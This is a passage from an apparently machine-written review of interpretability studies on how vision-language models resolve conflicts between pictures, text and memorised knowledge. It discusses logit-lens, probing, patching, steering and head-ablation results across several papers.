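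When Qwen3-VL reasoned in writing first, it reported the missing part in 29.4% of the edited pictures and got 97.1% of the originals right. These rates give a d′ of about 1.4 and a response bias (c) of about 1.2. Many of its misses therefore came from a high threshold for reporting a missing part.

### An image against the model's memory

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used all three methods on ten open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In their main test, they showed the models 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as the blue banana, and asked what colour each object was. A second set of pictures reversed the usual sizes of objects, but they treat those results with caution because models often failed to change their answer when the question changed from "bigger" to "smaller".

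The first analysis used the logit lens to follow two colours through the layers, the one in the picture and the one the model remembered. The colour in the picture overtook the remembered one between 36% and 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model. At the last layer, it was ahead for 58% of the pictures in InternVL2-8B and 96% in LLaVA-OneVision. The remembered colour was ahead in only a minority of cases, and in even fewer for larger versions of the weaker models.

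Next, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested whether the models had encoded the picture less well when they failed. Probes could already read the visual attribute from hidden states a tenth of the way through the network, with an AUC above 0.86 in every model. The probes' average confidence differed by less than 0.03 between successes and failures. The researchers also calculated the distance between a model's hidden states for the altered picture and for an ordinary one. This distance barely predicted whether the model would succeed on a given picture (AUC 0.528).

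This is good evidence that the models did encode the alteration. It is weaker evidence about the colour itself. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test.

#### What predicts success

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also found that, across the seven smaller models, success correlated at 0.847 with the gap between the two colours' logits at the last layer, but at only 0.198 with the strength of encoding. Seven models are very few, and the first correlation is close to true by definition. A success is a picture for which the visual colour has the higher final logit, so a model with larger gaps in favour of that colour will naturally have more successes.

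InternVL2 may have answered correctly in some of the cases counted as failures. It succeeded on 58% of the pictures when judged by its final logits, but its accuracy was 83.6% in a later experiment on 293 of them.

#### Swapping the hidden states

In the patching experiment, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran each model on a picture of a blue banana and replaced the model's hidden states with those from a picture of a yellow one. Replacing them at every position in one layer changed 60% to 84% of answers from the picture's colour to the one learned in training. They regard this as proof that the layer affects the decision. But the swap amounts to showing the model the yellow banana, so we would expect most answers to change.

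The swap also changed answers in only one direction. None of the 900 cases changed from the remembered colour to the altered one. This is unsurprising, because hidden states from a yellow banana could hardly have produced the answer "blue". To show that memory had overridden the picture, the researchers would need a swap that corrected a wrong answer.

The narrower swaps are more informative. Replacing only the image positions produced most or all of the effect. Replacing only the text positions changed at most 2% of answers, and replacing only the last position changed at most 1%. The crossover was measured by applying the logit lens to that same last position, so it probably doesn't mark the point where the model's answer is determined.

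#### Steering

Finally, they tried to correct the failures by adding a fixed vector, the average difference between altered and ordinary pictures, to the hidden states. A more selective version adjusted 100 learned features instead. The best result was a gain of 3.8 percentage points for InternVL2, where the selective version corrected 14 of about 48 wrong answers but made 3 correct answers wrong. Steering worked best in the early layers and had almost no effect near the crossover.

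### Encoding a fact and representing a disagreement

In the blue-banana test, the image conflicts with what the model learned in training, and there is no passage. The test also doesn't show that the model detected the conflict, because the hidden states can contain "blue" from the picture while the weights supply "yellow" from training, without any part of the model representing that the two are incompatible.

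Similarly, in the Opera House example, one probe might detect the building in the photograph and another the name in the passage, but neither would show that the model had compared them. A researcher would need a third probe that detects whether the building and the name match.

A small example shows why this third probe can add information. Suppose the photograph and the passage each feature either the Opera House or the Eiffel Tower, in all four combinations. Let x be 1 if the photograph shows the Opera House and −1 if it shows the Eiffel Tower, and let y be the same for the passage. If the hidden state held only x and y separately, a linear probe could compute only ax + by + c. The constant c would have to be positive for the result to be positive on both mismatches, but negative for the result to be negative on both matches, so no linear probe could separate mismatches from matches. If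 a linear probe does succeed on balanced items like these, the model must already have combined the two sources.

A probe's success on MMKC-Bench items would prove less, because the probe could rely on leftover facts in the altered passages instead of the photograph. Even with balanced items, the combination of passage and image information might be a by-product of the model's processing that doesn't affect its answer.

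### Probes for the disagreement itself

Hua and colleagues trained such probes on photographs with captions naming the wrong object, and Tang and colleagues trained them on conflicts that arise during long written reasoning. *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues, 2025) used drawings of coloured shapes. *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter, 2026) paired chest X-rays with the wrong medical reports, which is the closest of these setups to comparing a passage with an image.

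| Study | Probe's score | Where the signal appears |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | High accuracy | From layer 10 of 28 |
| Hua and colleagues | Accuracy near 100% | Rises through the network to the final layers |
| Tang and colleagues | AUC of 0.93–0.99 | Strongest in layers 15–22 of two smaller models and around layer 39 of a larger one |
| Eldagla and colleagues | AUC of 0.64–0.65 | Next-to-last layer, the only one probed |

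#### Coloured shapes

Nguyen and colleagues took the most care to exclude shortcuts. Each picture showed a single shape, such as a blue circle, and the contradictory captions gave it another colour. They trained and tested the probe on different colours so that it couldn't succeed by memorising them. Some consistent captions mentioned the right colour, and others gave a second colour to a different shape, so the probe couldn't infer the label from the presence of a colour word or the number of colours.

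The probe's signal was only loosely related to the answer. The signal was consistently strong when LLaVA-OneVision did not clearly favour either colour, and weaker on average and more variable when the model strongly favoured one. But a strong signal could occur with any outcome, including a confident answer matching either source. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that detecting a conflict and resolving it may be separate processes. They also stress that the probe can't show whether the signal influences the answer.

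#### Photographs and captions

Hua and colleagues tested four 7-billion-parameter models. In the middle and later layers, probes could read both the object in the photograph and the one in the caption, whichever the question was about. The probe for whether the two were consistent peaked later, as one would expect if the model processes each source before comparing them. Hua and colleagues conclude that the models have access to the inconsistency "at least in principle", but that this doesn't show the models use it properly.

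They attribute the wrong answers to one source being more prominent than the other. To measure prominence, they clustered the hidden states and checked whether items in a cluster tended to share the photographed object or the captioned object. The difference between these two tendencies correlated with accuracy at 0.94. However, they used the last layer, where the hidden state already determines the answer, so a strong correlation is unsurprising.

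On one set of small photographs, Qwen2.5-VL reported the caption correctly 98.4% of the time but the picture only 31.4% of the time. Its hidden states clustered by caption even when the question was about the picture. Multiplying the output of one attention head by 10 raised accuracy on the pictures to 40.6%, while accuracy on the captions fell by less than a percentage point. The head can therefore affect which source the model reports, though most of the errors remained.

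#### Conflicts during reasoning

Tang and colleagues applied their probe to each token (a word or piece of a word) in more than 7,500 chains of reasoning from three models. The probe distinguished between no conflict and conflicts of image with text, image with memory, and text with memory. The high scores in the table come from taking the probe's strongest response within each marked stretch of text. When tokens were scored individually, the probe missed 46.6% of the conflicts.

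An automated process based on a language model labelled the conflicting stretches in the reasoning, so the probe learned to recognise hidden states that accompany writing about a conflict. If a model detected a conflict but didn't write about it, the label was "no conflict". The results are therefore evidence about conflicts that appear in the reasoning, whether or not they reach the answer, and can't show whether a model detects conflicts it doesn't write about.

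Tang and colleagues also used the probe to guide what the models wrote, favouring words after which the probe predicted no conflict. For contradictions between image and text, this reduced the rate of conflict in one model's reasoning from 10% to 2%. Across the models, guidance lowered obvious errors by about 30%. Pushing a model towards the source that the benchmark treats as reliable was much easier than pushing it towards the other source. However, this method could also discourage a model from mentioning a real conflict, which would be a problem for a developer who wants users to receive warnings.

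#### X-rays and reports

Eldagla and colleagues prompted four open models to judge whether an X-ray supported a report, contradicted it, or was inconclusive. None answered "contradicts" for any of the 972 mismatched pairs. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave no valid answer in most cases, while Qwen2-VL answered "supports" at least 99% of the time.

An AUC of 0.65 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5, far below the 1.1 to 2.5 for the models' answers in MMKC-Bench. On the same task, the probe of InternVL2 reached 0.64 and a separate medical program for matching images with text reached 0.60. The internal states evidently contained a weak signal of a mismatch.

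Eldagla and colleagues then tested whether InternVL2 was detecting contradictions without reporting them. They calculated the average difference between its hidden states for mismatched and matched pairs and added this to the hidden states as it answered. Even at the highest strength, it never answered "contradicts", although the rate of "inconclusive" answers rose from 8.5% to 16.9%. With "inconclusive" removed as an option, it answered "contradicts" for at most 3.0% of any kind of mismatched pair, compared with 1.3% of matched pairs. They conclude that the model was uncertain and had no unreported verdict.

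Another explanation is that these general-purpose models can't read X-rays well enough. Eldagla and colleagues leave testing this basic ability to future work, along with measuring how much the probe learns from the report alone. Still, probes are nearly perfect for everyday objects, and this contrast suggests that the internal signal depends heavily on how easy the mismatch is to see. A misnamed landmark is probably harder to spot than a horse labelled as a car but easier than a subtle abnormality in a lung.

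### Text that overtakes the image

*MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* uses the logit lens to compare the answer an image supports with the answer a contradictory text supports. In LLaVA-1.6-7B's failures, the image's answer scored higher on average in the early and middle layers, and the text's answer scored higher in the late layers. The paper doesn't look for a signal of the disagreement itself.

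The study located the layer after which the model's predictions changed most abruptly and compared the balance between the text's answer and the picture's answer before and after it. The balance moved towards the text in 85% of failures and towards the picture in 89% of successes, so late changes weren't always harmful. As far as the logit lens can be trusted, this favours the view that in failures the model encoded the picture correctly and later overrode that information. It doesn't show that the model represented the two answers as incompatible.

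The study also proposes a correction that doesn't require knowing the right answer. It takes the model's leading answer at the layer of abrupt change and calculates

λ = D × (1 − ρ)

where D is that answer's probability at that layer and ρ is the share of the probability that survives to the end (at most 1). If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, ρ is 0.25 and λ is 0.6. The final scores are then a mixture with 60% of the weight on the earlier layer. This improved accuracy on conflicting items by up to 9.4 points in tests of five models. The formula responds to any confident answer that the model later drops, whether or not the text and the picture disagree, so λ isn't a conflict detector either.

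### Where the causal studies disagree

#### Which source wins by default

The arbitration study describes a model's memory overriding the image. Lietzow and colleagues studied the opposite failure, in which the image overrides memory, using recoloured pictures from the same collection and five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. They asked what colour a strawberry was either "here" or "usually". When asked about the usual colour, the models often gave the colour in the picture, and only 18% to 56% of their answers were correct.

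They then removed a group of attention heads, fewer than 5% of the total. This changed between 68% and 96% of the answers from memory but at most 7.5% of the answers from the picture. They conclude that models report the picture by default and need these heads to answer from memory.

The two studies are compatible, since answers usually followed the picture in the arbitration study as well. But Lietzow and colleagues identified attention heads by varying the question, so some of these heads may respond mainly to wording such as "usually". When they identified heads by varying the picture instead, removing those heads changed up to 40.6% of the answers that came from the picture. The difference between the two sources remained but was smaller.

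#### Whether conflicts have a stage of their own

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, question whether models have any special process for conflicts. They tested eleven open models on pictures that defy expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. To trace the visual evidence, they replaced hidden states with those from a grey version of the picture, either at the image positions or at the position where the model answers. In all eleven models, the evidence moved from the image positions to the answer position between 53% and 74% of the way through the network.

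This timing may explain why swapping the last position had almost no effect in the arbitration study. In two LLaVA models that both studies tested, the crossover came about 40% of the way through the layers, but the evidence reached the answer position only at 57% or 58%. Lietzow and colleagues, who patched the last position at every layer, also found that this position mattered mostly in the second half of the layers.

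Nine of the models processed pictures by a similar route whether the picture agreed or conflicted with what they had learned. Vankadaru and DuTell infer that learned knowledge overrides the picture within the ordinary pathway for reading images. If so, "arbitration" describes the outcome but may not be a separate mechanism that a developer could repair. Amplifying the 20 heads that contributed most to the answer supported by the picture corrected only 12% to 33% of the failures, and did not reliably help on a second set of pictures.

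They also found that perception matters more than the arbitration study suggests. Blurring a picture made models, including the current commercial models GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, more likely to answer from memory. Sharpening or enlarging the unexpected object in a clear picture didn't help. Encoding quality may therefore matter little among clear pictures, which models already encode well enough, but a great deal when the picture is poor. Even so, picture clarity and the strength of the model's expectation together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in outcomes.

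#### How late the text takes over

*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* reports evidence that the late override is not general. In its logit-lens results, LLaVA-v1.6's answer is settled in the middle of the network, while Qwen2.5-VL's switches sharply in the late layers. The study of late textual bias, however, found the late switch in a LLaVA-1.6 model. The results may differ because one study used artificial scenes and the other used photographs.

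LLaVA followed the picture in 9.2% of cases and Qwen in 80.7%. Replacing MLP components at the point where each model commits to an answer changed 73.3% of Qwen's text-based answers but only 23.4% of LLaVA's. A correction aimed at one layer or component could therefore work well in one model and poorly in another.

#### A comparison that comes too late

The timing results of Paraselli and colleagues suggest a possibility between missing a conflict and overriding it, which is that the model may connect a false statement with the person it describes too late to suppress recall of the true fact. When a prompt names the person, the model can make this connection early enough. When the prompt shows a photograph instead, the model takes more layers to identify the person and has already begun to recall the fact by then, so it answers from memory more often.

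In that case, the model can identify the person and process the statement, but it connects them too late for the statement to override what it remembers. Written reasoning gives the model more steps in which to make the connection, but it didn't close the gap between names and photographs. Adding visual information had an effect.
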